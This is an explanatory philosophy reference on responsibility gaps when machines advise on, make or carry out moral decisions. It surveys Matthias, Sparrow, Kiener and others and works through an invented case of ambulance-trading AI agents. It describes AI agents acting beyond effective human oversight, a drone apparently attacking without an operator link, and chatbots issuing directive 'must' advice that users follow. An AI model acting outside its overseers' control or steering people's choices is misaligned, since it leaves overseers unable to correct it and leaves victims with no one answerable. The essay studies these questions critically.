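# Could a society that relies on machine moral judgement lose track of who is responsible for harm?

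## What would it mean to lose track of responsibility?

People are morally responsible for their conduct when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. After a harm, people use this idea to work out who owes the victims an explanation, an apology or money, and who should act differently next time. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn had begun to create a "responsibility gap", because the less people can predict and control what such a machine does, the less they can fairly be blamed for it. Philosophers still dispute whether such gaps exist.

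Matthias worried about cases where nobody is a proper target for blame. A society could also lose track of responsibility in simpler ways. Two towns might each have a fatal accident for which nobody is ever held to account, one because nobody was at fault, the other because a clerk threw away the records. The two cases look similar from the outside but need quite different remedies. Could a society end up like one of these towns if it lets machines advise on, make and carry out a large share of its decisions about what ought to be done?

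### Advice, decision and action

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. "Autonomous" means less here than in moral philosophy, where an autonomous person acts on her own thoughts and motives. In computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), it tends to mean only that a system can perform complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods without human help. The examples in Lauwaert and Oimann's *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* include a robot dog from 1999 that learns to fit its walk to its owner's house, and the software behind Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. That software hands out tasks, checks the results and pays the workers. An AI agent is an autonomous system that runs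 on an AI model, plans, uses software tools and can pass tasks to other agents. An autonomous system's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and has authority over it.

Some of these machines produce outputs about what ought to be done or who should get priority. Such an output is a machine moral judgement, whether or not the machine understands anything about morality. It can be advice, a decision, or an action.

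When a machine only gives advice, a person still makes the choice, at least officially. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people treated a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. In 68,000 prompts from two public collections of chatbot use, this behaviour grew between 2023 and 2026. The study also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 participants, who often did not know they were doing this and disliked it once they saw the analysis. That group was small, and prompts don't show what people did after asking.

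Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, people sought personal advice in about 6% of them, mostly on health, careers, relationships and money. Only some of that advice is moral in a strict sense, but advice can come close to a ruling. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which a chatbot told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, substance use and dating, and the users answered "you're right" and "I'll do it".

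A machine's decision stands unless somebody intervenes. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Trystan Goetze gives the everyday example of a bank whose software collects an applicant's details, pulls a credit report and grants or refuses a loan based on the score. An applicant who meets a human adviser can mention that she is a student, ask for the reasons, and complain to the adviser's boss if the reasons are bad. The software can process only the kinds of data its designers provided for. Goetze grants that the adviser may be prejudiced and could follow much the same simple procedure, but with the software the applicant no longer has somebody to argue with. The moral stakes are more obvious when similar software allocates healthcare, and Goetze mentions such systems that favoured white patients.

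In the third form, the machine carries out its own judgement. An automated driving system brakes for one hazard and steers around another before a person could review its decision and disagree. Weapons are a grimmer example. Lauwaert and Oimann cite a report by a United Nations panel of experts on Libya that mentions the Kargu-2, a drone that may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers with no data link to its operator. It remains unclear to what extent fully autonomous weapons exist.

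### What "responsible" can mean

Lauwaert and Oimann use two stories about a scientist to distinguish causal from moral responsibility. In the first, she is working with a glass tube of poison when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and several colleagues die. In the second, she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose. She causes the deaths in both stories, but only in the second could others rightly condemn or punish her. Causing a harm is therefore not enough to deserve blame, but a person must have played some part in causing it, even if only by giving the order.

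Moral responsibility has different components, and a machine can disturb one without affecting another. One component is answerability, which means owing others the reasons for what one did, mostly in everyday situations. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) calls it "moral accountability". The paper's examples include friends who ask why someone came late or turned down a job, and a doctor who cannot tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis because she cannot explain how the software she used to reach it works.

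Accountability is more threatening than answerability because it means being open to blame, sanction or demands for repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes Gary Watson's influential account, which ties accountability to the demands people make of one another and the adverse treatment that may follow when someone fails to meet them. Watson thinks that because this treatment can hurt, it raises questions of fairness that merely judging someone's character does not. Answerability and accountability do not always go together. The doctor may explain her reasoning perfectly and still have been reckless, and not knowing why one did something is a weak excuse.

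Liability is a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. Goetze recalls that in the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of computer ethics, proposed holding software developers strictly liable, as makers of hazardous materials can be. Developers would have to pay for the harm their products cause even if they did nothing wrong. Under such a rule, a victim might be fully compensated and still have nobody it makes sense to be angry with.

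So far we have considered responsibility for harm that has already happened, but people also have a duty to prevent harm. Long before the fly, the scientist had a duty to check the tubes for cracks and make sure the room was sealed. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that developers of autonomous systems must think harder about bad effects than other engineers do, because they hand decisions to a machine whose choices they often cannot predict. Anyone who neglects such a duty may later be blamed. In an essay for the Blog of the APA, Goetze extends the idea to duties after the harm. Parents whose child has done damage are expected to apologise and put things right, although nobody blames them as if they had done it themselves. Goetze thinks the people who build and run a loan system owe its victims something similar.

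### When a person deserves blame

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it. She must have been able to know what her action might lead to. She must also have been free to choose, which many people take to mean that she could have acted otherwise. An underlying condition is that she is a moral agent, a being that can understand and respond to moral reasons and so can deserve praise or blame.

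An ordinary crash shows how each condition excuses when it fails. A car rolls across a junction and hits a cyclist.

A driver can cause a collision with a cyclist without being to blame for it. If a four-year-old climbs into the driver's seat and lets off the handbrake, she causes the collision, but small children are not yet moral agents, so it would not be sensible to blame her, though people may well blame whoever left the car open. An adult who has stopped at the line is a moral agent, but she has no control over the car's movement if a lorry shoves it over the line from behind. If faulty signals show green to both roads, a driver can do exactly what she means to do and still have no reason to expect a cyclist in front of her. If a passenger forces her at gunpoint to drive through a red light, she knows what might happen but has no reasonable alternative.

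Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. If a driver ignores a warning light for a month and her brakes then fail, most people would blame her even though she did not know they would fail that morning, because they trace the blame back to her earlier choice. Philosophers disagree about what she must have known or believed when she made that choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a strict view, defended mainly by Gideon Rosen, Neil Levy and Michael Zimmerman, on which blame must trace back to something the person did while consciously believing it was wrong. Levy and Zimmerman add that such moments are rare, and conclude that people deserve blame much less often than people usually think. Their opponents require less, such as a belief the person held but was not thinking about at the time,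 or just the capacity to have realised that the act was wrong. The dispute matters for machines because few people who install software believe, as they do it, that they are doing wrong. On the strict view most of them would escape blame, but so would most careless drivers, so it would be odd to attribute that result to the software.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. In a version of his story set at the junction, the driver decides by herself to jump the light because she is late. Unknown to her, the passenger has a gun and would have forced her through if she had shown any sign of slowing. She could not have stopped, yet she seems as blameworthy as any other driver who jumps a light, since the gun played no part in what she did. Critics reply that she still had a limited alternative, because she could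 have begun to slow down. If Frankfurt is right, "it would have happened anyway" is a weaker excuse than it seems, including for an official who approves a machine's recommendation that would have gone through without her.

### Four ways to lose track

The following division is this reference's own, although its first two items follow a distinction that philosophers already draw.

1. **A responsibility gap.** Someone seems to deserve blame for a harm, although no one meets the conditions for it to the degree that seems due.
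2. **A failure of tracing.** Someone is responsible, but the evidence does not show who.
3. **A failure of enforcement.** People know who is responsible, and nobody makes that party answer, pay or change.
4. **A decline of the practice.** People stop taking responsibility, or stop asking who is responsible.

The phrase "to the degree" in the first item follows *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), which defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and the amount we should assign according to robust intuitions. A gap may therefore remain even when some people carry part of the blame. There is no gap where nobody has the intuition that someone is responsible. If a storm flattens a house despite every reasonable precaution, the owner has nobody to blame, and no party to the debate finds that puzzling.

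Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate the second item with chewing gum. Someone who steps in it knows that a person dropped it and did wrong, but can't find out who, because the culprit is long gone. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, and nearly two hundred people died. An inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault for a fitting penalty. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose account Da Silva quotes, uses the case to argue that the blame available can fall short of the blame due. Lauwaert and Oimann instead identify several culpable people, including a crewman who was asleep while the doors stood open and someone who never checked them. They think the difficulty is knowing how much responsibility each person had, which is known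 as the problem of many hands.

The choice between these readings matters in practice. Fuller records of who did what on board would have helped if Lauwaert and Oimann have the better reading, but if Pettit does, even perfect records would only have documented the shortfall. Preventing a responsibility gap requires making sure, before any harm occurs, that somebody has enough control and knowledge to deserve blame if things go wrong. The alternative is a rule under which somebody pays or makes amends regardless of fault, though strictly this compensates for the gap rather than closing it. Preventing failures of tracing requires evidence, namely identifiers for each machine and an audit trail, which is a record of a system's inputs, decisions and actions that investigators can use to reconstruct events later.

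Neither does much about enforcement. If the police know who drove through the junction but the prosecutor has no budget, or the driver's employer is too powerful to challenge, another camera at the lights will change nothing. Someone needs the authority, the means and the will to act on what the camera shows. A decline in the practice of asking who is responsible is probably the hardest of the four to repair, because courts, regulators and archives all depend on somebody bringing a complaint or opening a file. A town that has come to see its crashes as unavoidable may have excellent cameras that nobody checks. The remedy is to change habits and expectations, and to have institutions that ask who is responsible whether or not a victim does.

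Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point about their own four gaps, which they sort by the kind of responsibility at stake. They criticise people who expect better technology or a new liability law to solve the whole problem, since software that explains itself may help with answerability without making it any clearer who is to blame. They also think the gaps make one another worse. The more often people who design and run a system can legitimately avoid blame, the less reason they have to take care, and victims who never find anyone to be angry at may come to doubt that anyone can understand or put right a wrong at all. This argument relies on claims about incentives and feelings, so it needs evidence about how people actually behave.

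### The heatwave case

The following case is invented. A city ambulance service uses a model from company A to rank emergency calls by who morally ought to get help first. AI agents from company B act on the rankings. They send out ambulances, and they also lend vehicles to neighbouring services and borrow from them by dealing with those services' agents. One human supervisor approves the rankings, 1,900 of them in an eight-hour shift, or about one every 15 seconds.

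Then a heatwave hits. Calls rise across the region, the agents trade faster, and their trades leave one district without ambulances. Forty people die there. Investigators who examined any single ranking, approval or trade from that day would find nothing wrong with it.

The case involves all three forms of machine moral judgement. The supervisor receives the ranking as advice, though at 15 seconds a call it is close to a decision, and the agents then act on it. It is still unclear whether company B kept a record of the trades, whether anyone at either company had foreseen that a district could run empty, and whether the city will hold an inquiry or just publish its average response time for the month.

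## Can an autonomous system cause harm for which no one is responsible?

If someone leaves a candle burning and the house catches fire, people blame that person, but if the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses this example to explain how people ordinarily divide responsibility for the things they use. The operator learns what the thing will do from a manual or, in the candle's case, from common knowledge. She can then predict and control it, and by using it she accepts responsibility for the results. If it does something the manual did not mention, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that machines that learn disrupt this division of responsibility, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer knows what the machines will do.

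### From learning machines to missing blame

Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a Mars rover by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss as it does with other accidents. He then imagines a rover that steers itself, using pictures of the ground it has already crossed and a record of how hard each crossing was. If this rover falls into a hole, the technician can say she gave no command. The programmer can say her method was sound and the rover relied on pictures it took after landing, which she had never seen.

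Better programming would not remove the problem. Matthias describes lifts in a ninety-storey tower that learn passenger traffic by trial and error. If a week-long conference fills the 34th floor, the software should leave idle lifts there until the conference ends. It can find such patterns only by experimenting, and some experiments will go badly. In his example, an executive waits half an hour on the 34th floor and misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not use that proof to predict what a lift will do on a particular morning.

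Matthias argues that programmers gradually lose control over the machines they build. They can inspect and correct every line of a conventional program, but they can't do this with a neural network, which stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so they have to test it with examples. If the network keeps learning while in use, those tests go out of date. Human supervision often doesn't solve this problem. Matthias gives the example of cancer-detecting software for rural areas that have no senior pathologist, which would be unnecessary if a pathologist were there to check each machine. He doesn't think giving up such machines is realistic.

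Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity that would normally count as a war crime. He considers the people who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon itself. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), set out his reasons for rejecting all of them. A weapon that learns may come to act more on its experience than on its original program, which excuses the programmers. The officer's orders no longer determine which targets the weapon selects, so it would be unfair to blame her. The weapon lacks anything like a person's inner life, and few writers on responsibility gaps would blame today's machines. Sparrow called for a ban on such weapons, partly because he thought none of these candidates could be held responsible.

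Their shared argument runs as follows.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a learning machine has enough control or foresight over some of what it does.
3. The machine is not a fitting target for blame.
4. So if nobody else is to blame, some of the harm it does is harm for which nobody deserves blame.

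This is still not enough to establish a responsibility gap. Nobody deserves blame for the loss of the radio-controlled rover, and Matthias doesn't see that as a problem. He must also show that when a learning machine causes harm, blame is warranted but no one can justly be blamed.

### When missing blame is a gap

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposed a test for responsibility gaps in 2019, which Da Silva quotes. There is a gap when a "merely minimal agent" does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A minimal agent is something that acts but is not a moral agent. Himmelreich requires an agent in order to rule out floods and landslides, which harm people but do not act.

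Matthias's examples give different results on this test. A human lift attendant who stranded a passenger for half an hour while trying out a new routine would have to explain herself, so the lift may leave a responsibility gap. The cancer software is a less convincing example. Its makers designed it to raise false alarms when in doubt, since missing a cancer is worse, and a careful pathologist with a poor sample might do the same without deserving blame. The comparison with a human can also be hard to set up, because an attendant who knew only what the lift's sensors recorded would often have an excuse too.

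Köhler, Roughley and Sauer had offered a different account the year before. In their view, a gap exists when it seems fitting to hold someone to account for a harm to a certain degree, but there is either no candidate or only candidates who deserve less than that. Da Silva's mismatch definition comes from this account, and unlike Himmelreich's test, it allows gaps where somebody is partly to blame.

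Lauwaert and Oimann give an example of the difference. A soldier means to kill a terror suspect with a semi-automatic drone. The drone searches the area, reports that it has found him, and waits for the order to fire. Because of a manufacturing defect, it has found the wrong man, and the soldier gives the order. They think most people would hold the soldier responsible, but less so than if he had shot the man with a pistol. Himmelreich would find no gap here, since someone is responsible. On the mismatch definition, there is a gap unless the manufacturer or someone else deserves the rest of the blame.

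The mismatch definition relies heavily on people's sense of how much blame is due, which may be wrong. Steven Kraaijeveld, whose work Oimann and Tollon discuss, argues that our retributive intuitions are a poor guide when robots do harm. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer are themselves sceptical about responsibility gaps. Da Silva replies in effect that a gap requires a robust and plausibly justified intuition, not just a flash of anger at a machine. But the two aren't easy to tell apart after a disaster.

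### Control over the risk

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that people can be to blame for harm even if they don't control the events that cause it. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure while driving and badly injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but they hold her responsible because she knew she might have one and chose to drive anyway. In their view, an army officer who arms a child soldier is likewise responsible if the child kills civilians, even though the officer could not direct the shots. They see no relevant difference between these people and a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the owner of a self-driving car.

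Himmelreich makes a similar point about the commander. She may have no control over a particular killing, but she controls the risk of it because she can decide not to use the weapon. This is a good reason to reject the view that a machine's independence excuses everyone behind it.

Himmelreich's argument shows that the commander could deserve blame, but not that she does. Suppose the driver has gone ten years without a seizure, takes her medicine every day, and has her doctor's permission to drive. She controls the risk as before, by deciding whether to get into the car, but it would be harsh to blame her for the accident. Blame seems to depend on whether she should have taken the risk. This is harder to see in the child soldier example, because arming a child is wrong whatever happens next. To find out whether the commander deserves blame, we need to know what she could foresee and what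 precautions she took.

### How much does anyone have to foresee?

Matthias anticipates the reply that makers can foresee errors statistically. They might know, for example, that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses this reply in a footnote because such a figure does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. He dismisses it too quickly, since a drunk driver can't predict whether she will hit anyone, and nobody accepts this as an excuse.

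Heather Roff, who like Sparrow believes that autonomous weapons create responsibility gaps, accepts that programmers must take due care, but argues that they could be responsible for a wrongful act only if they had a certain degree of knowledge that it would occur. Lauwaert and Oimann think that less knowledge is enough, and that a person need only be able to foresee the kind of accident. The owner of a self-driving car does not know when or where it will crash, but she knows, or should know, that such cars can hit cyclists. They accept that a gap may therefore remain where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of accident.

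Matthias could agree with much of this. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning about their dangers, but he treats that as a separate question from who is responsible for what a lift did on a given day. The separation looks artificial in the drunk driver's case, because people blame her for the death on the basis of her decision to drive. It makes more sense when a manufacturer gave the warning and sold a good product, because there was no bad decision to blame it for.

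### Reckless or unlucky

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say when they occur, which he argues is far from clear. According to Da Silva, Königs calls the gaps a "philosophical mirage" because harm from AI comes from reckless or malicious developers or users. Other sceptics, including Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, say that where it is reasonable to believe nobody is responsible, we should call the harm an accident and distrust our urge to punish. Together, these replies imply that there is no gap, because if it was reckless to deploy a machine nobody could predict, someone is to blame, and if it was reasonable, the harm was bad luck.

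A reckless person takes a risk without a good enough reason, so using an unpredictable system is not always reckless. A hospital may have an excellent reason to use software whose behaviour it cannot predict if the software misses fewer cancers than the hospital's doctors do. Refusing to use it might be the worse decision. As these machines improve, the sceptic therefore has to describe a larger share of the remaining harm as accidental.

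Some harms are hard to accept as accidents. Suppose an army tests an autonomous weapon for years, finds that it kills fewer civilians than soldiers do, and deploys it with every reasonable precaution. One day it kills a group of people who are trying to surrender. A soldier who did this would be a war criminal, but no soldier did it. People who believe in responsibility gaps object that the word "accident" treats these deaths like deaths from a falling tree, although the weapon selected the people it killed. Sceptics can answer that the selection only resembles a human choice, and that our horror is directed at a murderer who doesn't exist. Neither side is likely to persuade the other, because they disagree about what the weapon did.

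Large numbers make the difficulty worse. If a city's machines make a million decisions a day and each carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the city should expect about one death a day. Each decision may be reasonable, but it would be odd to call the yearly total bad luck. Sceptics can fairly point out that road traffic is already like this. Matthias himself says of the cancer software that society as a whole decides to accept the risk because it expects the benefits to be greater. But somebody took part in that decision, and the people it harmed can ask for the reasons even if the decision was a good one.

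### Too many people to answer for it

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI leaves too many people responsible for harm, not too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's story of a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. People would be appalled if the driver shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. He calls this "strict moral answerability". It applies to anyone who caused or helped to cause a harm and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

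Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A father who could not take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or, if he can't, make it up to them or at least apologise. Likewise, the driver had every reason not to hit the child, and now that he has, explaining himself to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do.

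Many people may be answerable for harm caused by an autonomous vehicle. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. Following Michael Zimmerman, he denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people become responsible. Testers, regulators, safety consultants and executives may be answerable as well. However, Carol would not be answerable for a crash if she had only designed a faulty backup system that never came into play.

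This creates a practical problem, which is central to Kiener's paper. Nobody has the means to hold all these people answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that someone might volunteer to take responsibility, so that others could hold her answerable without treating her unfairly.

Not everyone accepts that the lorry driver is answerable. David Shoemaker thinks that people are answerable for what reflects their judgement, and this driver has no bad judgement to reconsider. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can also accept Kiener's whole argument and object that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable way of answering to one another, it is unclear what blame would add, and that people can still be blamed if their answers reveal a fault.

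That is a reasonable challenge, but the example of the lorry driver makes it look easier to meet than it is. One man facing two grieving parents can give them something that thirty employees, each saying they did their best, may not. New kinds of harm raise a further difficulty. Kiener says that people who build and use AI must guard against the risks normally associated with what they are doing. If a machine causes a kind of harm nobody has seen or imagined, it's not obvious that anyone had a duty to guard against it. If no one did, no one would be answerable in the cases where a responsibility gap is most plausible.

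Daniel Tigard also denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice with several parts, so people can still ask for reasons when there is no one to blame. Da Silva objects that one part cannot always substitute for another. If a bank's software lost a customer's savings and the bank fully explained how, she would still want her money back and probably someone to blame.

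### One problem or several

The ambulance service could suffer from all four of the gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish:

- **Culpability gap:** nobody deserves blame for the deaths.
- **Moral accountability gap:** the supervisor cannot explain a ranking she approved, even to herself.
- **Public accountability gap:** residents cannot get the city's reasons for how it sends out ambulances.
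- **Active responsibility gap:** engineers and staff do not understand what they ought to be doing to keep the system safe.

Matthias and Sparrow were worried about culpability. Da Silva would reserve the word "gap" for the mismatch in responsibility, because the four problems have different causes. Kiener and Tigard are more persuasive about explanations than about culpability, which is a reason to treat the problems separately, whatever we call them.

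Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp prefer the term "control gaps" to "responsibility gaps". They argue that harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. The real problem, in their view, is a machine with too little control over its own behaviour to keep its risks morally acceptable. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp calls the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Engineers and regulators can look for problems of control before anyone gets hurt, but the idea is less useful to bereaved people who want to know whom to speak to.

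Lauwaert and Oimann doubt that a responsibility gap would be a disaster even if one existed. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent the same harm from happening again, and a programmer may be able to do that by repairing the system. Another is to affirm the worth of the victim, and a funeral does that too. The point about prevention is sound as long as someone makes the repair. The funeral seems a weaker substitute, because the mourners never doubted that the victim mattered. The people who did the harm, or society at large, can acknowledge that the victim mattered through an apology or a punishment.

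Oimann and Tollon think the whole debate repeats an older one about responsibility in general. On one view, certain facts about a person, such as her control and knowledge, make her responsible, and other people's reactions are at best a guide to those facts. The other view comes from Peter Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment", which many philosophers read as saying that our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. Defenders of this view usually require that the reaction be fitting, so a majority couldn't make toddlers responsible by resenting them.

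Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by the language they use. Five of them base responsibility on facts about the person. Of these, Sparrow and Roff believe in responsibility gaps, while Himmelreich, Kraaijeveld and John Danaher do not. The other two, Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, start from our practices of holding people responsible and see no gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes in gaps, and they infer that much of the disagreement is about responsibility and has little to do with technology.

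This explains well why Sparrow and Tigard seem to talk past each other. Sparrow looks for a person with the right abilities and finds none, while Tigard expects people to adapt their practices. This explains less about Sparrow and Himmelreich, who agree on what kind of thing responsibility is but reach opposite conclusions about the commander. They disagree about how much control and foresight blame requires, and the details of the machine and of what people knew about it do matter to that question.

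### What the ambulance service could have known

In the heatwave case, Matthias and Sparrow could argue that nobody at company B chose or could have predicted the trades that left a district without ambulances. They could add that a supervisor with 15 seconds for each ranking controlled very little. Himmelreich could answer that the city controlled the risk because it chose to let the agents trade ambulances.

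Suppose company B had simulated a very hot week before the launch, seen districts run out of ambulances, and launched the system unchanged. That would be reckless, and the agents' independence would not excuse anyone who knew. If company B never ran the simulation but any competent engineer would have, its ignorance would not excuse it either. Its responsibility also depends on what it told the city, for the reason Matthias gives about manuals. A clear warning that districts could run out of ambulances would move much of the responsibility to the officials who received it, particularly if they could have required a minimum number of ambulances in each district and did not.

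Now suppose everyone took care. Company B tested the agents against past heatwaves and found no problem, the city set a minimum for every district, and independent reviewers expected the new service to save more lives than the old one. The agents then made a series of trades that appeared to meet the minimum only because they counted ambulances that were still on their way back. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer could call the result a terrible accident. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps would say that a human dispatcher who knowingly lent out a district's last ambulance in a heatwave would be to blame, but that there was no such dispatcher here. Kiener would expect the engineers, the supervisor and the officials all to answer to the families, because each had a duty to keep the district covered.

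The answer also depends on how precisely someone had to foresee the harm. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that particular series of trades, but a district running short on a very hot day is about the most obvious risk of lending out ambulances. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, as Lauwaert and Oimann think, then someone probably should have foreseen the shortage. An investigator would want to see the test results, any warnings from staff, and the records of earlier hot days. If the same district had come within one ambulance of running out in June, it would be very hard to call the deaths in August unforeseeable. Even so, she might find only that one engineer failed to run one test. That can seem too little blame for forty deaths, and anyone who accepts the mismatch definition could say that a gap remains.

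## Could the machine itself be responsible?

If the people behind an autonomous system deserve too little blame for the harm it did, the system itself may deserve the rest. The argument for responsibility gaps rules this out with the premise that a machine is not a fitting target for blame. That premise needs closer examination now that chatbots can give moral verdicts and defend them fluently.

### Verdicts, reasons and caring

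A machine that reliably gives good moral verdicts has shown only that it can produce them. Understanding the reasons for a verdict is a separate ability, and so is caring about those reasons or answering for what one did. A student who copies every answer in an ethics exam from the best philosopher in the class gives the right answers but couldn't explain any of them. A swindler might be able to explain why fraud wrongs his victims without caring that it does.

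A ranking model might put a child who has stopped breathing at the top of the list because similar calls in its training data were labelled urgent. Its ranking would match the moral reasons without the model having understood any of them. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), sceptics about machine moral agency say that a moral agent acts for reasons, while current systems merely act in accordance with them. James Moor drew a similar distinction in 2006, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. In his classification, a program that estimates the utility of each option handles ethics explicitly, but a full ethical agent can also justify its judgements.

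Accounts of moral agency differ over which abilities it requires. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require the least. They defend a "mind-less morality" in which, according to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), an agent can be accountable for moral actions without being responsible for them. This is little help in deciding whom to blame. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions, and holds that responsibility requires moral cognition as well. Non-human animals may have free will in this sense, but they largely lack moral cognition.

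Stricter accounts also require consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to be the agent. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) collects several of them. Kenneth Himma holds that deliberation and understanding both need consciousness, and Raffaele Rodogno believes that nobody can understand moral wrongness without experiencing moral emotions. People blame a swindler even if he doesn't care, because he knew better. So if blame depends on caring, it must depend only on the capacity to care, and a machine may lack that capacity.

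### An app for moral advice

Philosophers use the term "artificial moral advisor" for a hypothetical assistant that gives its user personal moral advice. In a case that originated with Sparrow, Adam's father Zack is in a coma after a car crash and has left no instructions. If the doctors do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they treat him, he may live another ten years in poor health. Adam installs an app that has learned from philosophy journals and from Adam's stated values, and he follows its recommendation.

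Philosophers who start from Aristotle's account of praise and blame argue that the app is not responsible for what happens to Zack. They add deliberation to the three usual conditions for responsibility, which are causation, freedom and knowledge, and conclude that the app meets none of the four.

- **Causation:** Adam set the purpose, opened the app and gave the doctors his answer.
- **Freedom:** the app's training data and Adam's preferences limit what it can recommend.
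- **Knowledge:** the app depends on what Adam tells it, and has no personal history to suggest what else it should ask.
- **Deliberation:** weighing the moral significance of an action takes practical wisdom, which people acquire through experience and the app lacks.

Adam therefore remains fully responsible. If the app helped him understand the decision, he deserves more blame for choosing badly and more praise for choosing well than someone who had no such help.

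This is convincing about advice, because Adam could have ignored the app. Company B's agents send out ambulances without waiting for a person to decide, which makes the causation condition harder to apply. People set the agents' purpose, but an employer sets a driver's purpose too, and the driver can still be to blame for a crash. Yang (2026) points out in *Against Moral Deference* that, on Aristotle's own view, people do not choose their ultimate ends either. Yang still thinks machines would fail the knowledge condition because they lack feeling. Knowledge and deliberation are better grounds for doubting that a machine can be responsible. Whether a more capable machine could meet those conditions depends partly on whether moral understanding needs feeling.

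### A moral agent that feels nothing

Semler argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot that has every sophisticated ability except consciousness. To be a moral agent, the robot would have to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. Semler argues that it could do all of this without feeling anything.

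Acting requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but these don't have to be felt. A person can take her passport to Zurich because she believes Switzerland is a country, without that belief feeling like anything. She can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any craving for it. If such states can guide people without being felt, they could guide a robot too. Moral concepts are more demanding, because using the word "wrong" correctly may not be enough to have one. It may also require the ability to recombine concepts, just as someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Semler does not claim that any existing system has concepts.

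This is the strongest recent case for machine moral agency, because it keeps the usual demanding criteria and argues that a machine could meet them. But its examples are less decisive than they look, because Kaitlyn and Thea feel plenty of other things, and Thea presumably wants the marker for the sake of something she cares about. Semler replies that Thea's wish to share her knowledge need not feel like anything either. That may be true of Thea, but it is harder to be confident that a being to which nothing has ever mattered could have such a wish.

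Semler argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025) that human and artificial moral agents would not be interchangeable, because the machines' lack of consciousness would still affect relationships and responsibility. Semler sees this as grounds for reserving some decisions for people.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make a related argument about personhood, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, a full member of society needs the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine could in principle have both without being able to feel pleasure or pain. They don't think current systems have these capacities, and they don't expect future models to develop them unless somebody designs them to. The capacities also have to persist over a life, so a copy of a model that runs for a few minutes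 is a doubtful candidate for personhood.

### Who would still be there to blame?

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text from a range of likely continuations. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that a system that works this way can't commit itself to anything, and so lacks the agency that responsibility requires. When a doctor tells a family that their father will be treated first, they can hold her to it an hour later. A model might give them one answer now and the opposite answer on the next run without breaking any commitment.

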